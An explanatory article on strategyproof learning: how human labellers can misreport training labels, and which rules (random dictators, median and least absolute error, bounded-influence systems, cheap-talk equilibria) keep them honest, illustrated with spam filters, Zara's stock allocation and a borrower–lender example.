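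The general limit for equally weighted labellers is 3 − 2/*n*. Meir and colleagues prove it by treating the number of messages on which two sets of labels differ as a distance. A simple version of the argument covers both kinds of dictator. Let *E* be the total errors of the best allowed filter, and let *e*ᵢ be the number of those errors on labeller *i*'s labels. Suppose *i* is the dictator.

- The filter that *i* prefers contradicts at most *e*ᵢ of *i*'s labels, because otherwise *i* would prefer the best filter.
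- Each of the two filters therefore differs from *i*'s labels on at most *e*ᵢ messages, so they differ from each other on at most 2*e*ᵢ messages.
- Switching from the best filter to *i*'s preferred filter adds at most 2*e*ᵢ errors for each of the other *n* − 1 labellers, and none for *i*.

The total is at most *E* + 2(*n* − 1)*e*ᵢ. In the worst case for a fixed dictator, all the errors of the best filter fall on the dictator's labels, so *e*ᵢ equals *E* and the limit is (2*n* − 1)*E*. With a random draw, *e*ᵢ is *E*/*n* on average, so the expected total is at most

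*E* + 2(*n* − 1)*E*/*n* = (3 − 2/*n*)*E*

The limit is lower if each labeller's labels fit some allowed filter perfectly. Labeller *i*'s preferred filter then makes no errors on *i*'s labels, so it differs from the best filter on only *e*ᵢ messages. Switching from the best filter to *i*'s removes the *e*ᵢ errors on *i*'s labels and adds at most *e*ᵢ errors for each other labeller. On average, this gives at most (2 − 2/*n*)*E* errors. The example with three messages fails this condition, because neither passing nor blocking everything matches the labels of Sales and HR.

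Both calculations depend on shared inputs, because the dictator's labels limit everyone else's errors only if all the managers care about the same messages. If they cared about different messages, a filter that suited the dictator could be wrong about every message the dictator never sees. Meir and colleagues had shown earlier that without shared inputs, the ratio of any deterministic strategyproof rule can grow with the total number of labels, which is 3,000 for three managers with 1,000 messages each.

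The managers must also agree on how much each message matters. Suppose the dictator wants to pass the price list and block the other two messages, but cares far more about the price list. Honest labels would lead the best-fit rule to block all three, so the dictator would do better to label another message as work-related. Meir and colleagues say that strategyproofness is likewise no longer guaranteed when judges disagree on the importance of different issues.

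### Why no other lottery does better

A case with three newsletters comes close to the worst ratios for both a fixed and a random dictator. Suppose that the filter can pass only one of the newsletters A, B and C, and that none of the three managers wants C. All three have labelled the same 100 issues of each newsletter.

| | Manager 1 | Manager 2 | Manager 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues of A labelled work-related | 99 | 100 | 100 | 299 |
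| Issues of B labelled work-related | 100 | 1 | 1 | 102 |
| Errors if only A passes | 101 | 1 | 1 | 103 |
| Errors if only B passes | 99 | 199 | 199 | 497 |

Manager 1 barely prefers B, while the other two strongly prefer A. If manager 1 is the fixed dictator, the filter makes 497 errors, 4.8 times the minimum. With a random dictator, it makes about 234 on average, or 2.3 times the minimum. For three labellers, the limits on these ratios are 5 and 2.33. If the managers voted for their favourite newsletter, A would win here, but such a vote isn't strategyproof because, with three options, someone whose favourite has no chance can gain by voting for their second choice.

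The 2011 paper by Meir and colleagues uses this kind of case to prove that no strategyproof rule can guarantee less than 3 − 2/*n* for every set of classifiers. The labellers in the proof want everything from one source, nothing from another and part of what comes from a third. Each labeller has a clear ranking of the three classifiers. If the best scores 0 and the worst scores 1, the middle one scores α, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the labels for the third source. For manager 1, newsletter A has an α of 0.01, so it is almost as good as B.

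The main step is to show that a strategyproof rule must ignore α. If two reports with the same ranking but different values of α led to different results, some labeller could gain by misreporting α. The rule therefore depends only on the rankings, so it is a voting rule. Gibbard proved in 1977 that any strategyproof randomized voting rule is a lottery over dictatorships and rules that can return only two fixed candidates. A rule that can return only A or B does very badly if everyone wants C, so a good lottery must almost always choose a dictatorship. If the labeller with the highest chance of being chosen as dictator has manager 1's labels and everyone else has manager 2's, the ratio approaches 3 − 2/*n* as the number of issues grows.

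Meir and colleagues conclude that a rule that must work for every set of classifiers needs dictators to ensure honesty, even if it may use chance. For two classifiers, the strike committee's squared-weight lottery achieves a ratio of 2. Meir and colleagues left open whether any lottery can do better than 2 − 2/*n* when the labels fit some allowed classifier perfectly.

If the labellers have different weights, the designer can improve the lottery by adjusting the odds. Drawing labellers in proportion to their weights gives a limit of 3 − 2*w*, where *w* is the smallest weight, so the limit approaches 3 if one labeller has very little weight. Using squared weights does not solve this, because the ratio can exceed 2.4 with three labellers. Meir and colleagues instead draw each labeller with a probability proportional to *w*ᵢ/(1 − *w*ᵢ), so the limit never exceeds 3 − 2/*n* for *n* labellers.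 If Sales has half the weight and HR and R&D have a quarter each, this raises Sales's chance from 50% to 60% and lowers the limit from 2.5 to 2.2.

### Messages that nobody has labelled yet

The managers care more about future messages than about the 1,000 old ones, so no rule that makes real use of the labels can be exactly strategyproof, even with only one labeller. The same was true for the strike representatives who had asked only some of their assistants. Suppose HR alone trains a filter that must either pass or block everything from Sales. HR considers 60% of all Sales messages to be spam, so it wants to block them. But the sample contains only three messages, and HR finds two of them useful. If HR labels them honestly, the best-fit rule passes everything, but if it labels all three as spam, it gets the filter it wants.

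Meir and colleagues note that payments could not guarantee honesty in such a case either. The organisation could avoid the problem by asking HR directly which filter it prefers. That is easy with only two filters, but people who can judge a message often can't judge a filter with thousands of settings.

Large samples are rarely so misleading, which makes an approximate guarantee possible. Meir and colleagues assume that nobody lies for a gain below some small amount ε, such as one percentage point of error. They call this ε-truthfulness. The argument then has three steps:

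1. If the sample is large enough, every allowed filter very probably has about the same error on the sample as on all future messages, from each manager's point of view.
2. Honest labels then give the winner of the draw a filter that is within ε of the best one for that manager. Lying could not gain more than ε, so the managers label honestly.
3. The expected error of the lottery is therefore at most 3 − 2/*n* times the lowest possible error, plus ε. A misleading sample can still produce a bad filter, but this happens too rarely to add much to the average.

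The sample has to be larger if ε is smaller or the set of allowed filters is more varied, but the required size grows only logarithmically with the number of managers. The proof also assumes a random sample of the messages the managers care about. The last 1,000 messages might not be random, for example if many of them are about the Christmas party.

ε-truthfulness seems reasonable for people who find lying unpleasant or not worth the effort, and it does not require managers to know what future messages will look like. It does not cover a manager who wrongly believes that lying will help a lot. Under a random dictator, however, such a mistake affects the filter only if that manager wins the draw.

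Meir and colleagues also analyse the opposite assumption, that managers always use their best strategy. With a random dictator, this means working out which allowed filter would be best for all future messages and labelling the sample exactly as that filter would. Many of these labels may be false, yet the same limit on errors applies, and the necessary sample size no longer depends on the number of managers. HR's false labels illustrate why, since they reflect its view of all Sales messages, while its honest labels would describe only an unlucky sample. This strategy is demanding, however, because managers must know both their future mail and the best filter for it.

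### Would an organisation accept a lottery?

HR and Sales might reasonably object to a random dictator. They agree on all three messages from Sales and outnumber R&D, yet they have a one-in-three chance of losing everything Sales sends. The limit of 3 − 2/*n* applies to the average over possible draws, so the result of a single draw can be worse. The organisation could hold a new draw whenever it retrains the filter, which would spread influence more evenly over time, but the filter's behaviour might then change abruptly between versions.

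The lottery also wastes information. Only one manager's labels count, so that person's honest mistakes affect the filter, whereas combining all the labels could correct many of them. The approximation ratio does not measure this loss, because the model treats every label as an opinion rather than as right or wrong. The loss would be serious in a task with correct answers, such as recognising messages that contain malware. However, the organisation could hold the draw first and spare the other managers from labelling 1,000 messages.

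The objection is weaker when the managers mostly agree. If the best filter contradicts 3% of the labels of ten managers, the expected error under a random dictator is at most 2.8 times that, or 8.4%. When the managers disagree and the best filter contradicts 30% of the labels, the bound is 84%, which guarantees almost nothing.

An organisation that rejects lotteries can instead use a filter with one on-off switch per sender and set each switch independently by projected majority. This is strategyproof because a label for a Sales message has no effect on any other sender's messages. Each switch causes at most three times the minimum errors for its sender, so the whole filter also makes at most three times its minimum, however many senders there are. The random dictator's limit for ten managers is 2.8 times the minimum, so the guarantee without a lottery is only slightly weaker.

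The drawback is a cruder filter. The approximation ratio does not measure this loss because it compares a rule only with the best allowed classifier. A filter that recognises only the sender makes at least four errors on the three messages from Sales, and projected majority makes five. A filter that could distinguish a price list from a lunch break would make two errors if everyone labelled honestly.

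## Shop managers reporting demand: numerical labels

Many models predict a quantity instead of choosing between two labels. Their training labels are numbers, which a labeller can misreport by any amount. The Spanish fashion chain Zara faced this problem when it distributed clothes among its shops.

Caro and Gallien worked with Zara and described its original process in *Inventory Management of a Fast-Fashion Retail Network* (2007). Each week, shop managers received a list of the articles in the central warehouse, without the quantities in stock, and replied with the number they wanted of each size. There was no limit on these requests, according to Zara's finance chief, quoted in SupplyChainBrain's *Combining Art With Science, Zara Competes With 'Fast Fashion'*. Warehouse staff then changed the requests, usually downwards, until the total matched the stock. The managers' rewards depended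 mainly on sales in their own shops. Caro and Gallien believed that managers therefore often asked for more than they needed, especially when they suspected a popular article would run short.

The new process forecast demand from the managers' requests and past sales, and a program then calculated the shipments. Dekel and colleagues point out that the forecasts came from regression, which fits a function that predicts a number. Caro, Gallien and colleagues (2010) reported in *Zara Uses Operations Research to Reengineer Its Global Distribution Process* that the new process raised sales by 3–4% in a field experiment. But managers still had a reason to inflate their requests, because the requests still affected the forecasts. The 2010 paper suggested that Zara might eventually reward managers for accurate forecasts.

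Chen and colleagues cite the case as one with "ample evidence" of manipulation. This seems too strong, since Caro and Gallien presented the inflated requests as their belief, not a measurement. They were also describing the old process, in which people made the cuts by hand.

### Exaggerating an average

Suppose a chain wants to rate, from 0 to 10, how well a new coat will sell in one town. It asks the managers of its three shops there and uses the average of their answers. The managers' true labels are 4 for Dina, 5 for Emil and 9 for Faye. The rating decides how many coats every shop receives, so each manager wants it as close as possible to their own true label.

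| Reports | Dina | Emil | Faye | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 4 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Dina exaggerates | 0 | 5 | 9 | 4.67 |
| Faye exaggerates too | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The last row is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own report. Dina would like a lower rating and Faye a higher one, but their reports are already at opposite ends of the scale. Emil has the rating he wants. His report is honest only because Dina's and Faye's exaggerations balance around his label. If they were honest, he would report 2 to bring the mean down from 6 to 5.

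The equilibrium rating of 5 is also the median, or middle value, of the true labels, but the two do not always match. Hossain and Shah (2020), in *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression*, cite a general formula by the economists Renault and Trannoy. With *n* people and a scale from 0 to 10, the equilibrium is the median of a list of the *n* true labels and the *n* + 1 fixed numbers 0, 10/*n*, 20/*n* and so on up to 10. For the three managers, the list is 0, 3.33, **4**, **5**, 6.67, **9** and 10, with the true labels in bold, and its median is 5.

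If the true labels were 7, 8 and 9, the same formula would give 7, although the honest mean and median are both 8. The two managers who want a higher rating can raise their reports only to 10, and the third can keep the average at 7 by reporting 1. The difference can remain in a large group. If 100 managers have true labels spread evenly between 8 and 10, the honest mean and median are both 9, but the equilibrium is about 8.3, with about five in six managers reporting 10 and the rest reporting 0.

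Asking for honest labels and applying the formula directly gives the equilibrium rating without the lies. This rule is strategyproof, like the projected majority rule for the strike committee, and both build the exaggeration into the calculation. Hossain and Shah prove that for a large family of regression methods, as long as reports have a lower and an upper limit, there is always an equilibrium, all equilibria lead to the same predictions, and some strategyproof rule produces those predictions from honest labels.

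### Why the median removes the incentive

The mean and the median both give the rating that best fits the labels, but under different measures of error. The mean minimises squared loss, which is the sum of the squared differences between the rating and the labels. The median minimises absolute loss, which is the sum of the sizes of those differences. For the labels 4, 5 and 9, the mean is 6 and the median is 5. A rating of 6 has the lower squared loss, at 4 + 1 + 9 = 14 compared with 1 + 0 + 16 = 17 for a rating of 5. A rating of 5 has the lower absolute loss, at 1 + 0 + 4 = 5 compared with 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 for a rating of 6.

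Each label in effect pulls the rating towards itself. Under squared loss, the pull is proportional to the label's distance from the rating, because a small step towards a label reduces the loss more when the label is farther away. Faye can therefore pull harder by reporting a higher number. Under absolute loss, a step towards a label reduces the loss by the same amount at any distance, so every label pulls equally hard and only its direction matters.

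If the chain used the median, Faye could report 10 instead of 9, but the median would stay at 5. To change it, she would have to report a number below 5, which would lower the rating and leave her worse off. Dina likewise could only raise the rating. Emil has no reason to misreport.

Dekel and colleagues prove that a best-fit rule can reward lying under squared loss and any other loss that grows steeper without limit as the distance increases. The only exceptions are trivial cases in which only one function is allowed or the allowed functions can match every possible combination of labels. In the second case nobody has to compromise, as with a spam filter that can treat each message separately.

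### Fitting a line

A chain would normally want a different forecast for each shop. Suppose the three shops have one, two and three floors, and the chain predicts sales with a straight line:

predicted sales = *a* + *b* × number of floors

The chain knows how many floors each shop has, so a manager can misreport only the expected sales. Each manager now cares about the prediction for their own shop, but all three predictions must lie on the same line.

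| | Dina (1 floor) | Emil (2 floors) | Faye (3 floors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Least squares, all honest | 3.5 | 6 | 8.5 |
| Least squares, Emil reports 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Least absolute error | 4 | 6.5 | 9 |

Least squares, the usual method, picks the line with the smallest squared loss. By misreporting his label, Emil can shift this line down by one unit and get exactly the prediction he wants, which makes the predictions worse for both colleagues. The line with the smallest absolute loss runs through Dina's and Faye's labels. Emil dislikes his prediction of 6.5, but this line remains the best fit whatever he reports.

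Dekel and colleagues prove that this works in general if each person supplies one label and the allowed functions form a convex set, which means that a blend of any two allowed functions is also allowed. Straight lines satisfy this condition. Several functions may have the same absolute loss, so the rule also needs a fixed way to break ties, such as choosing the function whose values are smallest overall. The rule is then strategyproof even against coalitions, so if a group lies together and one member gains, at least one other member must lose.

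The proof supposes that a coalition's lies change the fitted function from *f* to *g* without making any of the liars worse off, and derives a contradiction:

1. The prediction for each liar must have moved towards that person's true label or stayed where it was. A small enough step from *f* towards *g* therefore overshoots nobody's true label.
2. One can assume that each liar reported exactly what *g* predicts for them, since moving a false label onto *g* does not change the result. Each liar's true and false labels then lie in the same direction from *f*, unless the prediction did not move at all. Because absolute loss depends only on direction for a small step, the step changes the loss on the false labels by the same amount as the loss on the true labels.
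3. No step away from *f* can reduce the loss on the true labels, because *f* is the best fit to them. The small step therefore cannot reduce the loss on the false labels either.
4. Absolute loss has no separate valleys, so if the first step towards *g* brings no improvement, going the whole way brings none. The functions *f* and *g* therefore fit the false labels equally well, and a similar argument shows that the tie-break cannot prefer *g*. The lies have changed nothing.

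Step 2 fails for squared loss, where the false label's distance also matters.

The theorem alone would not have solved Zara's problem, because it assumes that people want an accurate prediction for their own input and do not care about the predictions for other people's inputs. But when stock is scarce, a manager benefits if the forecasts for other shops fall. A manager who earns more by selling more may also prefer too many coats to too few. Under least absolute error, this manager would then have a reason to report honestly how many coats they want, which may be more than they expect to sell.

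### The accuracy lost to honesty

Least squares is popular partly because it is the most accurate method under some standard assumptions about random errors. Chen and colleagues therefore measure strategyproof rules by their squared loss. In the example with three shops, the line with the least absolute error has a squared loss of 2.25, compared with 1.5 for least squares with honest labels, so the ratio is 1.5. They prove that this ratio never exceeds the number of people, *n*. They left open whether another strategyproof rule could guarantee a lower ratio, but for some sets of four or more inputs, no such rule can guarantee a ratio below 2.

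The reason is that a strategyproof rule cannot average a person's report with everyone else's labels. Chen and colleagues show that if everyone else's labels stay fixed, the prediction for a person equals that person's report whenever the report falls within a certain interval. If the report falls outside the interval, the prediction is the nearest end. When the chain uses the median, for example, Emil's interval runs from 4 to 9, the labels of his two colleagues.

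Now suppose that three people have the inputs 1, 2 and 3 and a true label of 0, while a fourth has an input of about 3.15 and a positive label. For the fourth person, least squares predicts half of that label. If the label is 1, the prediction is 0.5 and the total squared loss is 0.5. A line that passes through the fourth label has a loss of at least 1, because it fits the other three badly. A line that predicts 0 or less for the fourth person also has a loss of at least 1.

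If the upper end of the fourth person's interval is above 0, the line must pass exactly through a label equal to that end. If the upper end is 0 or below, the rule predicts at most 0 for a label of 1. In both cases, the loss is at least twice the minimum.

Chen and colleagues also show that a rule based on absolute loss remains strategyproof against coalitions even if the designer gives people different weights or adds a convex penalty on the fitted function, which many methods use to keep models simple.

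Chen and colleagues state that another extension, to quantile regression, fails. A chain that would rather have leftover coats than empty shelves might use this method, which multiplies the error by a number *q* if the label is above the prediction and by 1 − *q* if it is below. Setting *q* = 0.5 gives the equivalent of least absolute error, and a larger *q* produces higher forecasts. All these rules are strategyproof when everyone gets the same prediction. But for lines, Chen and colleagues give an example with 20 people and *q* = 0.4 in which someone with a true label of 7.4 supposedly gains by reporting 2,000.

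This example appears to be a mistake. The best-fitting line for the 20 honest labels predicts about 1.6 for this person, so the true label is already above the line. Raising it further does not change the best fit. In fact, the positive result covers quantile regression too, because its error can be written as

½ × |label − prediction| + (*q* − ½) × (label − prediction)

The first term is half the absolute loss. In the second term, the labels add only a constant, which does not change the best-fitting line, and the predictions add a penalty that does not depend on the labels. Because this penalty is convex, quantile regression with a fixed tie-break is strategyproof.

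### What lying costs under least squares

If strategyproof rules lose accuracy, a designer might prefer to keep least squares and accept some lying. This option is worse for numerical labels than for the strike committee, where it was reasonable because universal exaggeration led to no more errors than projected majority.

Suppose ten managers rate a coat, nine with a true label of 10 and one with a true label of 9. If all of them report honestly, the mean is 9.9 and the squared loss is 0.9. The tenth manager can lower the mean to exactly 9 by reporting 0, and the others cannot raise it again because they already report the maximum. The squared loss rises to 9, ten times the minimum. Hossain and Shah use this kind of case to prove that the worst-case ratio of the loss under strategic reporting to the minimum loss grows in proportion to the number of people, *n*, when labels are averaged,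 even if only one person is strategic. That ratio is between *n* and 2*n*.

The median would do much better here, giving a rating of 10 with a squared loss of 1. For a single number, the median's squared loss is never more than twice the minimum, because the mean and the median always lie within one standard deviation of each other.

Fitting a line makes the problem worse. If Dina, Emil and Faye all act strategically under least squares and can report numbers from 0 to 10, they report 6.8, 0 and 10 in equilibrium, and the predictions are 4, 5.6 and 7.2. Emil reports 0 to pull his prediction down, and Dina has to overstate her sales to keep hers from falling too. The squared loss against their true labels is 3.6, compared with 1.5 if all three are honest and 2.25 for least absolute error.

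Hossain and Shah prove that this ratio has no upper limit for a broad group of regression methods, including ordinary least squares, but least absolute error never exceeds *n* times the minimum. These are worst cases, and an equilibrium also requires people to know a lot about each other's labels. Still, the comparison favours the strategyproof rule if the designer expects widespread lying.

### Several labels from each person

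Least absolute error is no longer strategyproof if people supply more than one label, as most labellers do. Suppose a chain uses one number to forecast sales in every week. Dina labels three weeks as 3, 3 and 9, and Emil labels two other weeks as 6 and 7. The median of the five labels is 6, which gives Dina a total absolute error of 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. If she reports her 9 as 0, the median falls to 3. Her error against her true labels drops to 6, while Emil's rises from 1 to 7. Dina gains in the same way as the economics representative in the strike vote.

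The repair also resembles projected majority. The chain can replace each of Dina's labels with her median, 3, and each of Emil's with a median of his, then take the median of all the replaced labels, which is 3. For a single number, Dekel and colleagues obtain a ratio of 3, now in absolute loss, and show that no strategyproof rule without payments can guarantee a lower ratio. They also give strong evidence that, for much richer sets of functions, no rule without payments can guarantee both honesty and reasonable accuracy.

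Payments would remove this restriction and even make squared loss usable. Dekel and colleagues use the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a standard method in economics that, in its common form, charges each person the amount by which their labels increase everyone else's loss. In the first example, Dina and Faye would have a combined squared loss of 12.5 if the chain ignored Emil and 13 if it included his honest label, so he would pay 0.5. Reporting 2 would reduce his own loss from 1 to 0, but raise theirs to 17 and his payment to 4.5. He would be worse off lying, at least if one unit of loss is worth one unit of money to him. Coalitions can still manipulate this mechanism.

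### Limiting each user's pull

Online platforms learn from people who may each supply thousands of labels, and usually cannot charge them for their influence. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproof Learning*, propose a system called Licchavi for this situation, first released in 2021. It learns a personal model for each user from that user's labels, and a shared model for decisions that affect everyone, such as which posts a social network should remove. A model here is a list of numbers, called parameters. The system chooses all the models together to minimise

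(errors of the personal models on their users' labels) + *w* × (sum of √(δ² + gap²) over all users and parameters)

The gap is the difference between a user's personal model and the shared model on one parameter. The second term behaves like squared loss for small gaps and like absolute loss for large ones. A user pulls on a parameter of the shared model with strength *w* × gap/√(δ² + gap²). With δ = 1, this is 0.45*w* for a gap of 0.5 and 0.98*w* for a gap of 5. The pull on any parameter can never exceed *w*, even if the user submits a million extreme labels. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this principle "one person, one unit-force vote".

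The number δ shrinks as a user supplies more labels. Someone with few labels therefore has a weaker pull, which is reasonable because the system has less information about what that person wants. When everyone supplies many labels, the shared model is close to the median of the personal models on each parameter. Proposals for training chatbots also include the idea of using a median.

Users can sometimes gain by lying even when their pull is limited. Farhadkhani and colleagues assume that users want the shared model to be as close as possible to their own preferred model, and show that Licchavi cannot guarantee honesty in general. It can if the error on a user's labels splits into separate parts, one for each parameter, so that labels about one parameter have no effect on another. The same kind of independence protects a spam filter with a separate switch for each sender. With very many users,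 there is also an approximate guarantee that an honest user's distance from the shared model is at most 1 + α times the smallest distance the user could achieve by lying, where α depends on how the users' preferred models are distributed.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also used Licchavi to adapt language models to tweets, and it performed well compared with similar methods. This experiment tested how well the system learns but did not test whether real users would label honestly. The limit on influence applies to each account, so a person with a thousand fake accounts could have a thousand times as much influence. Farhadkhani and colleagues therefore say that a safe system must accept data only from users whose identity it can verify.

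## A borrower and a lender: one informed source with a different aim

Zara's warehouse staff usually cut the shop managers' requests, which gave managers another reason to inflate them. The learning rules discussed so far take every label at face value, and the conflict is between labellers with different aims. If a single source supplies the data and has a different aim from the learner, the learner may expect distortion and try to correct for it.

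*Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender that learns a scoring rule from a user's data about loan applicants. The rule is a weighted sum of income and credit score. Suppose the user hopes to borrow from this lender, and so wants both weights to be 0.1 higher than the data justify.

| Income | Credit score | True label | Score from honest data | Score the borrower wants | False label that achieves it |
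|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 1.0 |

Least squares sets both weights to 1/3 with the true labels and to 0.43 with the false ones, which is exactly the value the borrower wants. But a lender that knows about the borrower's bias can subtract 0.1 from each weight. The borrower can then exaggerate twice as much, the lender can subtract twice as much, and so on.

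Ana misreported a label to bring the comment filter closer to her true labels. The borrower, however, wants a more generous rule than the true labels support, so the lender has good reason to discount the report. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) used a general model of advice from a biased expert to work out the stable outcomes this kind of reasoning can reach.

### Why only two grades survive

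Suppose the scoring rule is a single number from 0 to 1, and a higher number means more favourable loan decisions. The borrower knows the true score *x*, which is the number the lender would choose if it saw the honest data. The lender knows only that every value of *x* is equally likely. It chooses a number *a*, and its loss is (*a* − *x*)². The borrower wants *a* to be 0.1 higher than *x*, so the borrower's loss is (*a* − *x* − 0.1)². Both sides know this setup. The borrower's report affects the losses only through the lender's choice of *a*, and the lender cannot check the report.

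In equilibrium, the lender cannot learn the exact score. If it could, a borrower with a true score of 0.5 would send the report that normally means 0.6.

A vaguer report can work, however. Suppose the borrower says only whether the true score is "low" or "high", with the split at *t*. The lender's best response is the average true score in the reported grade, which is *t*/2 for "low" and (1 + *t*)/2 for "high". A borrower with a true score of exactly *t* must like both results equally, since otherwise borrowers just to one side of the split would switch grades. This borrower's preferred result, *t* + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the two:

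*t* + 0.1 = ½ × [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2] = (1 + 2*t*)/4

The solution is *t* = 0.3, so the lender responds with 0.15 to "low" and 0.65 to "high". A borrower with a true score of 0.25 wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.15, and so honestly reports "low". One with a true score of 0.35 wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, and so honestly reports "high". A split at 0.5 would fail because the lender would respond with 0.25 to "low" and 0.75 to "high", and a borrower with a true score of 0.45, who wants 0.55, would falsely report "high".

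A third grade is impossible at this bias. Let ℓ and ℓ′ be the lengths of the grades just below and just above a split at *t*. The lender's two responses are *t* − ℓ/2 and *t* + ℓ′/2, and their midpoint is *t* + (ℓ′ − ℓ)/4. This has to equal *t* + 0.1, so each grade must be 0.4 longer than the one below it. Two grades can fit, with lengths 0.3 and 0.7. With three, even if the lowest had almost no length, the other two would need at least 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to 1.2, more than the whole scale.

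Crawford and Sobel prove that reports take this interval form under much more general assumptions. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, Kono and Kandori (2021) correct incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and show that the theorem still holds.

### A fine scale with little information

For a bias of *b*, each grade must be 4*b* longer than the one below, so *N* grades fit on the scale only if 2*b* × *N*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. The table shows the most informative equilibrium for several biases. The typical error is the square root of the lender's average squared loss.

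| Bias | Grades | Splits | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

A small conflict of interest destroys a lot of information. With a bias of 0.01, the typical error is almost six times the bias. With a bias of 0.25, the lender learns nothing from the reports.

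A labelling form with a 100-point scale may therefore collect no more information than one with two buttons. At a bias of 0.1, a borrower with a true score of 0.6 can enter any number that the lender will read as "high". However precise that number looks, the lender cannot tell from it whether the true score is 0.35 or 0.95. Labels are least informative at the end of the scale that the labeller is biased towards.

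The vagueness does not deceive the lender or raise the borrower's average result, which is 0.5, the same as the average true score. Both sides lose from the borrower's freedom to exaggerate. The borrower's average squared loss is 0.041, but it would be 0.01 if the borrower could prove that the report was honest.

Even these outcomes are not guaranteed, because there is always another equilibrium in which the lender ignores all reports, so the borrower has no reason to make them informative. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) applies similar reasoning to searches. A shopper may overstate a preference for headphones at a certain price to offset a website's biased ranking, but if their interests conflict too much, the website may ignore the query.

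### A lender that commits to a rule

The lender would do better if it gave up its freedom to reinterpret reports. Suppose it promises to grant whatever score the borrower requests, up to 0.9. Borrowers with true scores of up to 0.8 request and receive 0.1 more than their true score, and the rest receive 0.9. The lender's average squared loss then falls from 0.031 in the two-grade equilibrium to 0.009, and the borrower's falls from 0.041 to 0.003.

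Borrowers have no reason to misstate what they want under this rule, just as under a strategyproof one. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) cites a related result in which the decision maker gains by committing to let an arbitrator decide based on the expert's messages.

The lender may find such a promise hard to keep. When a borrower requests 0.6, the lender can infer that the true score is 0.5 and would rather use that. If borrowers expect this, they will stop making accurate requests. A published rule that the lender cannot quietly adjust would be more credible than a private assurance.

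### From a single score to a dataset

Aryal and colleagues apply the theory of biased advice to training data. In their setup, the learner knows how likely each possible dataset is, but not which one the user has. A dataset matters only for the model the learner would fit to it, and the user wants a model that differs by a fixed bias from the one their honest data would produce. If the model has one parameter, every equilibrium divides its possible values into intervals. When, for example, one interval runs from 0.3 to 1, a user whose honest data would lead to 0.6 can submit any dataset that would lead to a value in that interval, since the learner will treat them all alike.

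If some values are more likely than others, the boundary between two adjacent grades is the midpoint of their average values minus the bias *b*. Every grade except the lowest must then be at least 2*b* long. With a bias of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, there can be at most six grades, whatever the distribution.

These results depend only on the gap between the two sides' aims, so they also hold if the learner is the biased party. Aryal and colleagues present their algorithms mainly as a way to protect users from companies whose models serve the companies' own interests.

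To find the user's best report when the parameter has a limited number of possible values, their algorithm:

1. Sorts the values and treats every run of neighbouring values as a possible grade.
2. Rules out any pair of adjacent grades in which a user would rather report the other grade.
3. Finds the sequence of remaining grades that covers all the values with the lowest average loss.

The running time grows with the cube of the number of values. But Aryal and colleagues prove that with three or more parameters the problem is NP-hard in general, which means no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

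The loan example is simpler because the borrower wants both weights to rise by the same amount, so the two sides disagree only about the sum of the weights. They agree on the difference, which expresses how much income should count relative to credit score. The borrower can therefore report the difference exactly and the sum only as a grade. This requires the sum and the difference to be statistically independent, because otherwise the difference would reveal information about the sum.

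Extra parameters can also help communication. If the possible models are spread symmetrically in all directions around their average, an informative equilibrium exists no matter how large the bias is.

Aryal and colleagues tested the algorithm on four datasets, including credit approvals and loans from the company Prosper, with two types of model. In all eight combinations, users did better on average with the calculated reports than they would have if the learner had ignored the reports. This is a weak test, and the reports formed an exact equilibrium in only about half of the 96 trials because the independence condition often failed. The calculation also included the learner's response, so the experiments do not show that a real lender would interpret data this way.

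### When training is noisy

A learner may not train on exactly the data it receives, for example because it adds random noise to protect privacy. Aryal and colleagues model this by adding a normally distributed error to the report. The grades then disappear, and users with different true scores send different reports, except at the two ends of the scale. A slightly higher report now makes a higher result slightly more likely, and users with higher true scores gain more from this. The same report therefore cannot be best for two users with different true scores unless the end of the scale stops them from going further.

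In one of their examples, the true score is either 0.8 or 0.9, the bias is 0.03 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. The user reports about 0.28 for a true score of 0.8, and 1 for a true score of 0.9. The reports are far apart so that the learner can usually distinguish them despite the noise. When the true score is 0.8, the user wants a result of 0.83, so they report about 0.28 rather than 0 to make the learner slightly more likely to confuse it with the higher score.

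Noise can make communication more informative. Blume and colleagues consider a channel that occasionally replaces the expert's message with a random one. With a bias of 0.1 and an error in one message out of 126, three grades become possible, with splits at 0.04 and 0.32. In their construction, every error looks like a report of the lowest grade, so the receiver responds to that grade with 0.1 instead of 0.02. This is closer to what experts with very low scores want, so they no longer need to exaggerate. The receiver's average squared loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.03. The gain is small and depends on how the errors look to the receiver, so it is hardly a reason to add noise to real training data.

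### If the bias is unknown or the response is not optimal

A lender that doesn't know the bias cannot calculate the right discount. Some borrowers may exaggerate a lot and others not at all. Blume and colleagues describe a variant of the model in which the bias is uncertain. In this variant, an unbiased expert can still reveal low scores exactly, but high reports remain suspect because a biased expert would send them too. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a real learner may also have only a rough idea of which datasets are likely.

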